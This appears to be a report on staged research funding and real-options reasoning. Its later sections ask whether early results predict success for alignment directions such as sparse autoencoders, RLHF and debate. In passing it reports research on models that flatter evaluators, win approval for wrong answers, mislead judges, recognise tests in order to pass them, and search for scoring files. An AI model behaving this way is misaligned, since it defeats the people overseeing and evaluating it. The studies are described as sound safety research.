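Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, stages its funding more simply, paying for large, multi-year projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, according to the call for its trustworthy AI programme (Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026)). Researchers report their progress and plans, and Schmidt Sciences expects to fund later years if the science goes well. As with DARPA's contract options, funding stops unless the funder decides to continue.

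The organisation that made the first payment can also provide the follow-on money, so the team doesn't have to find a new funder just as its results become interesting. But if Schmidt Sciences often refuses to fund a second year, researchers may struggle to hire people for more than one year.

Before the Alignment Project, AISI planned a more explicit seed scheme in a related field, the study of how society can withstand the effects of AI. The scheme's Q&A, AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), published under the institute's earlier name, describes exploratory grants of up to £200,000. One of the main measures of their success was whether they identified "promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2". AISI's *Grants* lists 20 projects from the first phase but no call for the second.

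The same page describes the Challenge Fund, which awards £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. AISI may add money or computing time in individual cases, but it has not announced a larger programme for successful projects to enter.

The table compares the main arrangements.

| Scheme | Grant size | Duration | Rule for continuing | Source of follow-on money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
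| ARIA, Technical Area 2, Phase 1 | £1m shared by up to five teams | 3.5 months | New competition, open to everyone | £18m from ARIA, since cancelled |
| ARIA, cybersecurity teams | About £2.5m–£3.5m | 10–15 months | ARIA approves a new target every eight weeks | Possible extra money from ARIA |
| AISI, Alignment Project | £50,000–£1m | Usually 6–24 months | Milestone reports, with no scheduled renewal | Extra money on request, not guaranteed |
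| AISI, systemic safety | Up to £200,000 | First of two planned phases | First-phase results would guide the second | Planned larger grants, not yet announced |
| Schmidt Sciences | Set for large, multi-year projects | One year at a time | Yearly decision based on progress and plans | Schmidt Sciences |

### Which arrangements contain a usable option?

Technical Area 2 certainly contained a real option, since ARIA exercised it. Schmidt Sciences has an option to abandon every year, provided it is willing to end funding. The cybersecurity teams give ARIA an option to switch and perhaps to expand. AISI planned an option to expand its systemic safety work, but that option has little value without money for a second phase.

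Most Alignment Project grants are closer to one-off grants than to staged ones. If a project breaks down, the funders can save the unspent money. Stopping an average grant halfway through a year of even spending would save about £225,000. On a £50,000 grant lasting a few months, the saving would hardly justify the effort of deciding whether to stop. The right to expand the best projects would be more valuable, but the funders can do that only if one of them finds new money.

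The funders used the growth of the fund to support more projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million and explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the proposals reviewers had already examined. This was an option to expand the number of projects. Because AISI had more good proposals than money, a late donor could add projects without running a new competition.

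The coalition could instead have held some money back. If the earlier invented figures applied here, about 21% of the 60 projects, or 13, would produce a good signal. Follow-on programmes at £2 million each would then cost £26 million, nearly as much as the whole first round. With half the fund in reserve, the coalition could have made 30 average grants, expected about six good signals and paid for all six programmes, but it would have tested only half as many directions. Holding money back would be a poor choice if the projects are valuable mainly for their own results, or if members of the coalition will pay to continue the best ones anyway.

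## Do funders stop failing projects, and does staging improve results?

In the seed-grant example, the right to stop was worth $3.1 million, but only because the funder stopped after every bad signal. Real funders often have reasons to continue. The researchers want to keep going, the officer who chose the project may not want to report a failure, and there is usually an untried version of the idea.

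### What failing to stop costs

As before, the seed grant is worth $0.9 million if the funder renews none of the projects with bad signals and −$2.2 million if it renews them all. Each additional 10% of these projects that it wrongly renews lowers the grant's value by $0.31 million, so the value reaches zero when it renews about 29% of them.

For every 1,000 seed grants, 740 give a bad signal. If the funder renews 29% of these, it pays for about 215 programmes it should have refused, at a cost of about $1.07 billion. Only about six of the 215 are promising, and they return about $174 million. The loss of roughly $900 million cancels everything the funder gained from the good signals.

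The funder can also mistakenly stop a project after a good signal. This costs $4.23 million on average, almost the same as the $4.19 million lost by renewing a project after a bad one. But bad signals are nearly three times as common here, so a funder that is generally reluctant to stop projects loses more than one that is equally reluctant to continue them. The funder would have to stop projects after 82% of good signals to lose the whole $0.9 million this way.

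Giving a disappointing team a second seed grant is a much cheaper mistake than moving from a failed pilot study to a $5 million programme. If the second grant produces a good signal, the chance that the direction is promising returns to 10%, which is too low for the programme but high enough to justify a third seed grant. Working backwards from there gives an average loss of only about $5,000 on the second grant, assuming that the signals are independent and delay costs nothing.

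### When no result counts as failure

A funder may also continue a project because no result forces it to declare failure. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that options logic stops working in such cases. The holder of a share option only has to watch the share price, but a development team is trying to improve the asset, and what it learns depends on what it tries. Adner and Levinthal describe this as a move from "wait and see" to "act and see".

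No number of failures can prove that a project will never work, a problem Adner and Levinthal call the "impossibility of proving failure". Suppose a team has a year to build a battery that lasts for 1,000 charges, and its best battery lasts for 300. This shows only that the team could not reach the target with that much time and money. A different electrolyte might still work, or people might buy a 300-charge battery for emergency beacons.

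The more freely a team can change its technical approach or intended market, the more reasons it can find to carry on. Projects usually have no fixed expiry date either, so the decision to stop becomes a negotiation between people with different interests. An executive who oversees many projects can drop one without much harm, but that project's manager may know little about the alternatives and may have a career at stake. At one technology company, staff told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally agreed to end but kept reprieving.

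A company can protect itself by fixing a narrow goal and a strict deadline in advance, but it may then waste discoveries the team makes along the way. It would have to close the battery project even if the makers of emergency beacons wanted the product. Adner and Levinthal therefore think real options suit investments with well-specified uses, such as a foreign factory or a licence, better than the open-ended development of new technology. A valuation that wrongly assumes a company will stop a failing project can justify investments that ordinary NPV would have correctly rejected.

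### The replies

The same issue of the journal carried several replies. In one, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that stopping is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also change a project's size or put its results to a different use, so they would count the move to emergency beacons as part of the project's option value. They also argue that a company should revise its criteria as it learns, because criteria fixed on the first day depend on what people knew then.

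In one example, a team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services for public places. After McGrath became involved, the team decided to start in small markets where customers would pay for what the technology could already do. The company later folded the work into an existing business and closed the separate venture. It could change course more easily because it had spent less. The example shows how staging can limit a commitment, but a single case described by an adviser doesn't establish how often this happens.

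Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, suggest that organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases, because those that ignore option-like investments suffer for it. *Do Real Options Lead to Escalation of Commitment?* (2004) argues that companies are unlikely to persist irrationally unless they are regulated or do not seek profit. Neither reply is very reassuring about research funders, because most are government agencies or charities, and a charity with an endowment can make poor grants for decades without going out of business.

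Adner and Levinthal (2004) reply to their critics in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, objecting that they treat the problem as one of implementation. They argue that a company has to choose between stopping projects efficiently and remaining open to unexpected discoveries.

For valuing a grant, Adner and Levinthal have the better argument. McGrath and colleagues are right that changing direction can be valuable, but a funder can't count both the money it saves by stopping a project and the benefits of redirecting it. In the seed-grant example, the value after a bad signal is zero because the funder spends nothing more. If the funder would pay the team to try something else, it has to replace that zero with an estimate of what the new work would cost and achieve. One way is to treat the new idea as a new seed-grant application and compare it with the others.

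### When persistence is sensible

Psychologists call the tendency to keep investing in a failing course of action "escalation of commitment." Adner and Levinthal name several causes, including overconfidence, the political damage of admitting failure, and the difficulty of ignoring money already spent.

But a funder that continues after bad news isn't necessarily making this mistake. Li and colleagues explain that waiting to exit can have option value, because conditions may improve and restarting may be expensive. As an invented example, suppose it costs $300,000 to keep a research team together for another year and $1 million to rebuild it later. If there is a 40% chance that the funder will need the team next year, disbanding it has an expected cost of $400,000, so it is cheaper to keep the team.

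Real options theory predicts a "zone of inaction", in which results are too poor to justify starting a project but not poor enough to justify ending it. The zone widens as uncertainty grows and as restarting becomes more expensive.

Bragger and colleagues tested these predictions in experiments, which Li and colleagues summarise. In a computer simulation of a marketing decision, participants whose feedback varied more took longer to quit and invested more often. So did participants who could not buy more information. Both results fit the theory that people wait because waiting has value, but they also fit the psychological theory that ambiguous feedback makes it easier to keep hoping. The experiments show that feedback quality affects when people stop, but a simulated marketing decision leaves out the careers and friendships that a real grant involves.

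### ARPA-E's record

The most detailed figures on how a research funder uses its right to stop projects come from ARPA-E, the American energy research agency. Two consultants, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, analysed internal records from the agency's first six years for the US National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). They compiled the records during two visits to the agency and removed identifying details before taking them away (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024, *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*).

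The average award was $2.3 million. Each quarter, the team reported its progress and a programme director rated the project green, yellow or red. ARPA-E (2024), a guide for funded teams, defines green as on track, yellow as behind schedule but apparently recoverable, and red as significantly behind schedule or unlikely to meet the project's final targets. The agency's rating may differ from the team's own assessment.

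Directors rated 55% of quarters green, 38% yellow and 7% red. The table shows what happened in the following quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

A better rating followed 34% of red quarters. This probably overstates the chance of recovery, because each row adds up to 100% without a column for projects that ended. A project that ARPA-E closed after a red quarter had no next rating to include.

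ARPA-E terminated 25 of 440 completed projects early, or 5.7%. The rate may be as high as 10.7%, because the National Academies elsewhere count only 234 completed projects among the 471 that ARPA-E had started by the end of 2015. Either way, termination was much less common than serious trouble, since 39% of projects had at least one quarter rated red. All but three of the terminated projects were rated red when they ended.

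Over the same period, the average project's budget grew by $0.2 million, about 9% of the average award, and its duration grew by half a year. Azoulay and colleagues report that ARPA-E was more likely to increase budgets and durations than to cut them. But projects with good ratings were likely to receive more money, and ARPA-E was far more likely to terminate projects that missed major milestones. Azoulay and colleagues' findings are not independent of the National Academies' review, because all four of them worked on it.

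Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, analysed ARPA-E's decisions about its projects as options to abandon, contract or expand. They found that staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. This is some of the best evidence that a public funder can act on bad news, though it doesn't show that ARPA-E did so often enough.

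### What a low termination rate can mean

The least flattering explanation is that directors were reluctant to stop projects. ARPA-E left the decision to their discretion and had no automatic rule, such as ending a project after two red quarters in a row. The National Academies defend this discretion because a lead researcher's illness or family emergency could cause two bad quarters without making the research less promising, but the same discretion would also let a director protect a favourite project.

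The ratings may also miss some failures. At least 45% of projects added or deleted a milestone, and 17% did so in at least a quarter of the periods measured. These figures are probably too low, because the database did not separately record changes to a milestone's target or deadline. When a team missed a target that was too ambitious, the director might lower or drop the target, or move its deadline. A project could therefore go from red to green because the research had improved or because its milestones had become easier.

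This is the problem that Adner and Levinthal describe, but the data can't show how serious it was. The National Academies found that milestone changes and ratings were correlated but could not tell which caused which. That would require a record of why each milestone changed. Some changes also made the targets harder, since directors could raise later ones when a team met its early ones too easily.

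Most of the other explanations are more favourable to ARPA-E. It may have chosen good projects, since it accepted only 5% of applicants across its two rounds, although it did not choose only safe ones. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) found that about half the funded projects would have been rejected if the agency had ranked proposals by reviewers' scores. Directors also tended to favour proposals that reviewers disagreed about. A funder that takes such risks should probably expect to stop more projects than a cautious one.

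Funders may also have had little money left to save. If an average project spent its $2.3 million evenly over three years, it cost about $190,000 a quarter, so stopping it with two quarters left would save less than $400,000. If the final six months had a 5% chance of rescuing the project, it would be worth finishing as long as a success was worth more than $8 million.

ARPA-E could also save money by shortening a project, cutting its budget or letting it finish without an extension, none of which counts as an early termination. Similarly, the funder in the seed-grant example lets the small grant finish and saves money by refusing the large programme. ARPA-E's termination rate is therefore not an estimate of q. To estimate q, a funder would need to record each seed grant's signal before deciding on the next commitment, then count how many projects with bad signals received more money.

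A high termination rate would be just as hard to interpret. The US Energy Department's office for clean energy demonstrations had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 projects by November 2025, and GAO reports that 35 of them were due for termination. That is several times ARPA-E's rate, but it doesn't show that the office was better at recognising failure, because the cuts came during a much wider cancellation of energy awards under a new administration. Clean Air Task Force's *The High Cost of Retreat* counts 321 terminations that the department announced in October, mostly affecting states and districts represented by Democrats. A funder that stops projects for political reasons isn't exercising the option that the seed-grant calculation values.

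### Does staging produce better research?

Even a funder that stops the right projects may not get better research overall. Gates take up researchers' time, and the threat of losing money may lead them to choose safer work.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found that projects whose budgets ARPA-E had cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than other projects that ended up at a similar size. A project cut from $3 million to $2 million, for example, would be compared with other projects that cost $2 million in total. The lower output is what one would expect if directors identified weak projects and saved money by cutting their budgets.

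The cuts themselves could also explain this result. A team that plans for three years and loses the third may have spent the first two preparing for an experiment it can no longer run. ARPA-E did not choose at random which projects to cut, so nobody knows what they would have produced with their full budgets. Short-term outputs are also a poor measure for an agency that hopes a few projects will eventually transform an industry.

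ARPA-E's overall results look fairly good. In Physics Today's *ARPA-E can't reach the promised land alone*, Goldstein describes a study in which startups with ARPA-E awards obtained significantly more patents than the other groups of companies. They patented at twice the rate after their awards, even after she and her colleagues adjusted for other known influences. But ARPA-E also chose these companies, paid them and advised them on reaching the market, so we can't tell from the patents how much of the difference, if any, came from its right to stop projects.

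Some evidence favours leaving researchers alone. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute lets the scientists it funds choose and change their research directions. A 2011 study cited by Azoulay and colleagues found that these scientists published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had predefined aims. The two groups did not receive their funding at random, so the freedom may not explain the whole difference. But the finding fits a theory by the economist Gustavo Manso, which the National Academies also discuss. Manso argues that strict termination rules suit work that improves a known technology, while the search for new technologies needs tolerance for failure and a long horizon.

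Azoulay and colleagues suggest that ARPA-E avoids part of this conflict by letting its programme directors explore. A director can back a strange idea, drop it and try another without the whole programme failing. That may be true for the agency, but it doesn't protect researchers whose salaries depend on one of those projects.

Business evidence is also mixed. Li and colleagues cite a study by Berger, Ofek and Swary, which found that investors placed a higher value on firms that could recover more by closing down. Investors therefore seem to expect firms to use the option to abandon. But McGrath and colleagues cite Reuer and Leiblein, who found that firms with international operations did not have less downside risk. Options theory had suggested that they would, because they can move production between countries, but this flexibility helps little if firms don't use it.

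A more convincing test would randomly assign projects either to a gate with a real chance of termination or to a guaranteed full budget. The funder would then have to compare the results of everything each group's budget paid for, including new projects started with the savings. Comparing only the projects that passed the gate with the fully funded ones would make staging look better than it was.

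### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

McGrath and colleagues list 12 conditions linked in research on escalation to ending or redirecting a project. These include regular evaluation, limits on spending, visible costs, good alternative uses for the money, and separate responsibility for starting and judging a project. Much of the list comes from Montealegre and Keil, who also studied Denver International Airport's baggage system. They found that managers there recognised the problem, re-examined their plan, looked for alternatives and then exited the project. Because this was a single case, it can suggest remedies but not show how well they work.

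Regular evaluation has the most support, provided the evaluator can act on the results. ARPA-E's directors reviewed projects every quarter and made changes after poor performance. Better information also has some experimental support. Bragger's participants stopped sooner when their feedback varied less or when they could buy more of it.

The evidence that changing managers helps funders stop failing projects is weak, even though a new manager has no need to defend a predecessor's choice. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects had at least one change of programme director, and these projects were no more or less likely to end early than the others, after allowing for the type of organisation and the initial size and length of the award. The study included only 25 terminations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. ARPA-E's directors also leave after about three years whether or not their projects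 are failing, which is different from replacing a manager who is unwilling to stop a failing project.

Independent review is a more direct remedy. GAO says the Energy Department's demonstration office used independent assessments at key points to reduce organisational bias. The office lost 85% of its staff in the first half of 2025, including everyone who did those assessments. There is no good estimate of how much the assessments had improved the office's decisions, but the case shows that a funder can lose its safeguards while its projects are still running.

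The seed-grant example shows why independence could matter. Suppose, as in the earlier version with several stages, that the $5 million programme has a second gate after its first $1 million. In the middle column of the next table, the funder's mistakes at the two gates are independent. In the last column, the funder is attached to certain projects and continues them at both gates, whatever the signals.

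| Share of projects the funder wrongly continues | One gate | Two gates, independent mistakes | Two gates, same projects protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.90m | $1.06m | $1.06m |
| 10% | $0.59m | $0.95m | $0.73m |
| 29% | $0.00m | $0.60m | $0.11m |
| 50% | −$0.65m | $0.02m | −$0.57m |

If the funder's mistakes at the two gates are independent, it can wrongly continue half the projects that should stop at each gate and still break even. If it protects the same projects at both gates, it can wrongly continue only about 33% before it loses money, barely more than with one gate. A funder that adds a gate should therefore have the results judged by someone who did not choose the project and who has the authority to end it. Agreeing on the milestones before work begins should also help.

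## Does early alignment research reveal whether a direction will work?

A funder that is willing to stop projects still needs a signal informative enough to change its decision. In the seed-grant example, a good signal had a likelihood ratio of 4, and any ratio above 1.8 would have changed the funder's decision. Those figures were invented, and nobody appears to have measured the real ratio for alignment research. When a project has an encouraging first year, the funder should therefore ask how often directions that don't work also produce encouraging first years.

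The histories of four well-known directions give some idea.

| Direction | Early signal | Later outcome | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 2023: researchers find recognisable concepts inside small language models | 2025: Google DeepMind's team gives them lower priority. 2026: Anthropic uses them to monitor training | Two to three years |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017: the method works on simulated robots and video games | 2022: it reaches the public in chatbots, with flaws that remain | Five years |
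| Debate | 2022: debate does not significantly help human judges | 2026: training with debate makes a model less likely to fool its judge | Four years |
| Agent foundations at MIRI | From 2013: theorems, but no practical test | 2024: MIRI closes the team | Eleven years |

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few items, or "features", from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature will match a concept people can recognise, so that they could check a model's activations for signs of, say, deception.

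Early results from sparse autoencoders would have persuaded most funders to renew a grant. In 2023 two groups used the method to find features in small models for things like DNA sequences and legal terminology, according to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026). By 2024 developers had applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and then tried using them to detect harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues built several detectors and tested them on disguises that were not in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, was nearly perfect. A detector using one SAE feature could not even fit its training examples. One using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse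 on new ones. The team then gave SAE research lower priority.

Smith and colleagues write that "no individual negative result is a strong update", because nobody yet knew which tasks suited SAEs, but they also had other groups' disappointing results to go on. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simpler methods did as well as SAEs on several tasks. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results had "initially tricked" them, and that the gains vanished when they looked for a strong competing method.

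In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team says it had hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would make any activation interpretable. In the first six months after the best-known 2023 paper on SAEs, the team learned little about whether they could.

SAEs have since proved useful for some purposes. The AI company Anthropic used SAE features to screen transcripts from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's April 2026 system card. One feature flagged an episode in which the model searched for the files that would determine its score. But a newer method may be better at finding hidden motives. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a system that translates activations into sentences. Researchers trained a motive into a model, and auditors who used the system found it 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for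 auditors who had only other tools.

Whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "worked" depends on what the funder hoped for. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, distinguishes between recovering a model's true structure, finding features people can interpret, explaining the model's own computations, and being useful for a task. An SAE can do one of these without the others. A funder that wanted a complete account of how models think would still be disappointed, but one that wanted another monitoring tool has some return on its money.

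### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated the method in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. It reached the general public with ChatGPT in late 2022. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) credit it with a central role in making language models follow instructions.

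RLHF is the clearest case of an early success that led to a later one. But the later success came five years afterward and depended on progress in language models, which no one could have predicted from the results of a seed grant.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is only a partial success. Liu and colleagues explain that human evaluators often prefer flattering or persuasive answers to true ones, so models learn to flatter and persuade. The 2017 experiments could hardly have revealed the full problem, because evaluators could easily see whether a simulated robot had fallen over.

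### Debate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood. Early results were poor, as Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In 2022, debates between people did not make human judges significantly more accurate on questions about a text. A 2023 study found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. In 2024, results were good when the debaters had information the judge lacked, and mixed otherwise.

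Most of these studies tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, instead used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker AI judge decided whether to accept it. Without the critic, the model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy fell as training continued. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and then remained stable. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small improvement in peak accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

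This benefit appears only during training, so a funder that judged debate by the 2022 study would have been using the wrong test.

The new result is still fragile. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words because in early runs it won almost every time by writing at length. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

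Rhetorical tricks can sway human judges too. Liu and colleagues asked 369 people each to read an AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. When one side used tricks such as jargon, fallacies or extra length, judgments moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so this figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary debate would mislead people.

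Theoretical work on debate also continues. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* appeared in November 2026, and one of its authors is supported by ARIA and Coefficient Giving. After eight years, debate looks more promising than it did in 2022, but nobody knows whether it can supervise systems much more capable than their judges.

### Agent foundations

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, made agent foundations its main focus. Researchers in this field try to describe in exact mathematical terms how an ideal agent would reason and choose. In 2016 MIRI researchers published a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Other mathematicians could check the theorems in this work, but no experiment could show whether the work brought safe AI closer.

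MIRI (2024) reports that it began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. It then eliminated its agent foundations team, as former team member Abram Demski (2024) describes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*.

The closure is weak evidence that the ideas were wrong. MIRI had come to think that alignment research of any kind was unlikely to succeed in time unless governments slowed AI development. It was responding mainly to events outside the project, as ARIA was when it cancelled its £18 million award. Members of the team planned to continue the work independently.

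### Why these four cases are a biased sample

These four directions are in the table because they are famous. Directions that faded after one encouraging year, or that a funder dropped after a bad one, rarely get a published history. On a generous reading, two or three of the four succeeded, which is far above any sensible estimate of the success rate for speculative research. The cases can therefore illustrate how a signal misleads, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

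Even a funder that kept careful records would need a long time to estimate the missing probabilities. Suppose it made 100 seed grants and eventually learned that ten of the directions were promising. If eight of those ten had given a good signal, the true share of promising directions that do so could plausibly be from about 50% to 95%. The false-alarm rate would be easier to estimate. If 18 of the other 90 had given a good signal, it would probably be between 13% and 29%.

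### Will a result hold for stronger models?

Alignment researchers experiment on today's models but often want to know about more capable ones, so even an accurate experiment can fail to show whether a research direction will work on those later models.

Suppose that "promising" means that a direction will work on future systems. In this invented example, 60% of promising directions work on today's models, compared with 20% of the others. The seed grant is as accurate as before about what works today, giving a good signal for 80% of the directions that do and 20% of those that don't. As a result, 56% of promising directions and 32% of the others get a good signal. The likelihood ratio is 1.75, just below the required 1.8, so a grant that was worth $0.9 million now loses its full cost of $0.2 million.

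Early results can make a direction look better or worse than it is. RLHF works best when people can judge the output, so success on simple tasks may be weak evidence that it will work on tasks people cannot check. In 2023, debate may have looked less promising than it is, because GPT-4 was perhaps too weak a debater to test the idea fairly.

Small differences in set-up matter too. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model Wells and colleagues trained had already mastered most of its problems, and suspect that Wells and colleagues restricted its reasoning for that reason. Kenton and colleagues used a more capable model and gave it harder problems to learn from. Either difference might explain why cheating fell in one experiment and rose in the other, but the two studies alone are not enough to tell.

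The DeepMind interpretability team is wary of experiments on very small language models, since a researcher may end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. The team is more optimistic about experiments on the best current models, arguing that dangerous AI will probably resemble them if it arrives soon. A funder that expects a very different kind of AI should put less weight on almost any experiment available today.

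### What if the model recognises the test?

When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

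A model may also suspect that it is being tested without mentioning it. Anthropic used its method for translating activations into sentences and found signs of suspicion on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though the model never mentioned a suspicion. These figures are approximate because the translations sometimes contain invented details.

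When a seed grant tries out a new training method, models' ability to spot tests mainly increases false alarms. A method that makes a model behave well will improve its test scores, but so will one that only makes it better at spotting tests. If 80% of promising methods give a good signal and 45% of unpromising ones do too, the likelihood ratio is just under 1.8. Directions that do not depend on a model's behaviour, such as a mathematical proof, avoid this problem.

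### Proxies, and theory without them

Nobody can measure in a year whether a direction will make advanced AI safer, so researchers measure a proxy and hope it is related to safety. Work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shows that this relation can be weak.

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with restricted versions whose key parts they held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. They should have done much worse if these scores reflected real learning. In artificial data with known features, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The comparison with restricted versions comes close to measuring the false-alarm rate directly, because SAEs that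 had learned much less would have looked nearly as good to a funder.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six measures from the field's standard test suite. Two failed basic checks. At some settings, their scores fell as the sparse autoencoder trained longer, as if an untrained one were better. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each, from different random starting points. On many measures, each of the three rounds produced a different winner, so a team that ran the comparison only once would have chosen largely by chance.

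The DeepMind team learned more when it gave SAEs a practical task and compared them with other methods. But a practical task can still mislead. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made up of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

Theoretical work often has no proxy. Suppose 5% of promising theoretical directions, and 2% of the others, produce a theorem in the first year that outsiders recognise as important. The likelihood ratio is 2.5, high enough to change the decision in the seed-grant example, but such theorems are so rare that the grant would still lose about $0.17 million. The funder learns almost nothing from a year without one, since it multiplies the odds that the direction is promising by 0.97.

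### Is early failure more informative than early success?

This depends on how hard the test is. The next table applies three invented tests to the costs and payoff from the seed-grant example. Without a test, the funder would decline to fund the programme if the direction had a 10% chance of being promising. At 20%, it would commit immediately, which is worth $1 million.

| Test | Promising directions that pass | Others that pass | Success multiplies the odds by | Failure multiplies the odds by | Value of seeding first, at 10% | Value of seeding first, at 20% |
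|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 | −$0.20m | $2.15m |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | 4 | 0.25 | $0.90m | $3.00m |
| Hard | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.72 | $0.42m | $1.18m |

Failing a test is more informative when the test is easy, because almost every promising direction would pass. For example, it would be a very bad sign if a sparse autoencoder scored worse than a partly random one, but scoring slightly better would mean little. When the test is hard, passing is more informative than failing, because most promising directions fail and unpromising ones rarely pass.

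A test's more informative result is not always more useful to the funder. If a direction has a 10% chance of success, failing the easy test doesn't change the decision, because the funder would have declined anyway, and passing raises the chance to only 15%, which is still too low. At 20%, the same failure would stop the programme. Speculative directions usually start with a low chance of success, so their seed grants need tests that bad ideas rarely pass.

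The histories give little reason to treat early failure as final. Results from debate improved after several disappointing years, and SAEs gave disappointing results on one set of tasks but later helped with another. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that researchers could fix.

The DeepMind team nevertheless aims to find out within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and to drop it if it shows no promise. It allows exceptions for slower kinds of research and accepts that the rule may miss some breakthroughs. One reader objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work in advance. That is a fair objection to using the rule everywhere, but a two-week trial is short enough that a team can tolerate being wrong about many of them. A philanthropic funder may not be able to try again if the researchers find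 other jobs.

### Can anyone predict the result without doing the research?

If reviewers could tell which projects would succeed, a funder would have less need for seed grants. The largest body of evidence on whether they can comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose reviewers score each application before the work begins. Li and Agha analysed about 130,000 NIH grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that grants scored one standard deviation worse produced about 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer later patents.

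*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the data for the 102,740 funded grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20% of applications, because funding decisions are usually close in that range. Within that group, a more productive grant had about a 54% chance of having a better score than a less productive one, compared with 50% by chance. A pass-or-fail test that accurate might pass 54% of the productive grants and 46% of the others, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2.

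Reviewers may be better than this suggests. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), who worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that funded grants are a poor sample for testing peer review. The NIH rejects most applications that score poorly, funds the rest of them for particular reasons, and asks applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. The data therefore can't show how well reviewers separate good applications from the bad ones that were never funded.

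*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two ideas from conference papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas, let it search for earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended. On questions about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time and beat 25 human experts by a wide margin. That accuracy corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, the minimum in the seed-grant example. But choosing the better of two publishable methods is much easier than judging whether an unfamiliar direction will matter in five years.

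In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used records of more than 2,600 AI experiments, which had taken over 171,000 hours on high-end chips, and asked 13 language models to predict which changes would help most. Giving a model more research knowledge could improve its rankings more than switching to another model or letting it reason for longer. A funder's records of past projects, including failures, might therefore help a forecaster more than a slightly better AI model would.

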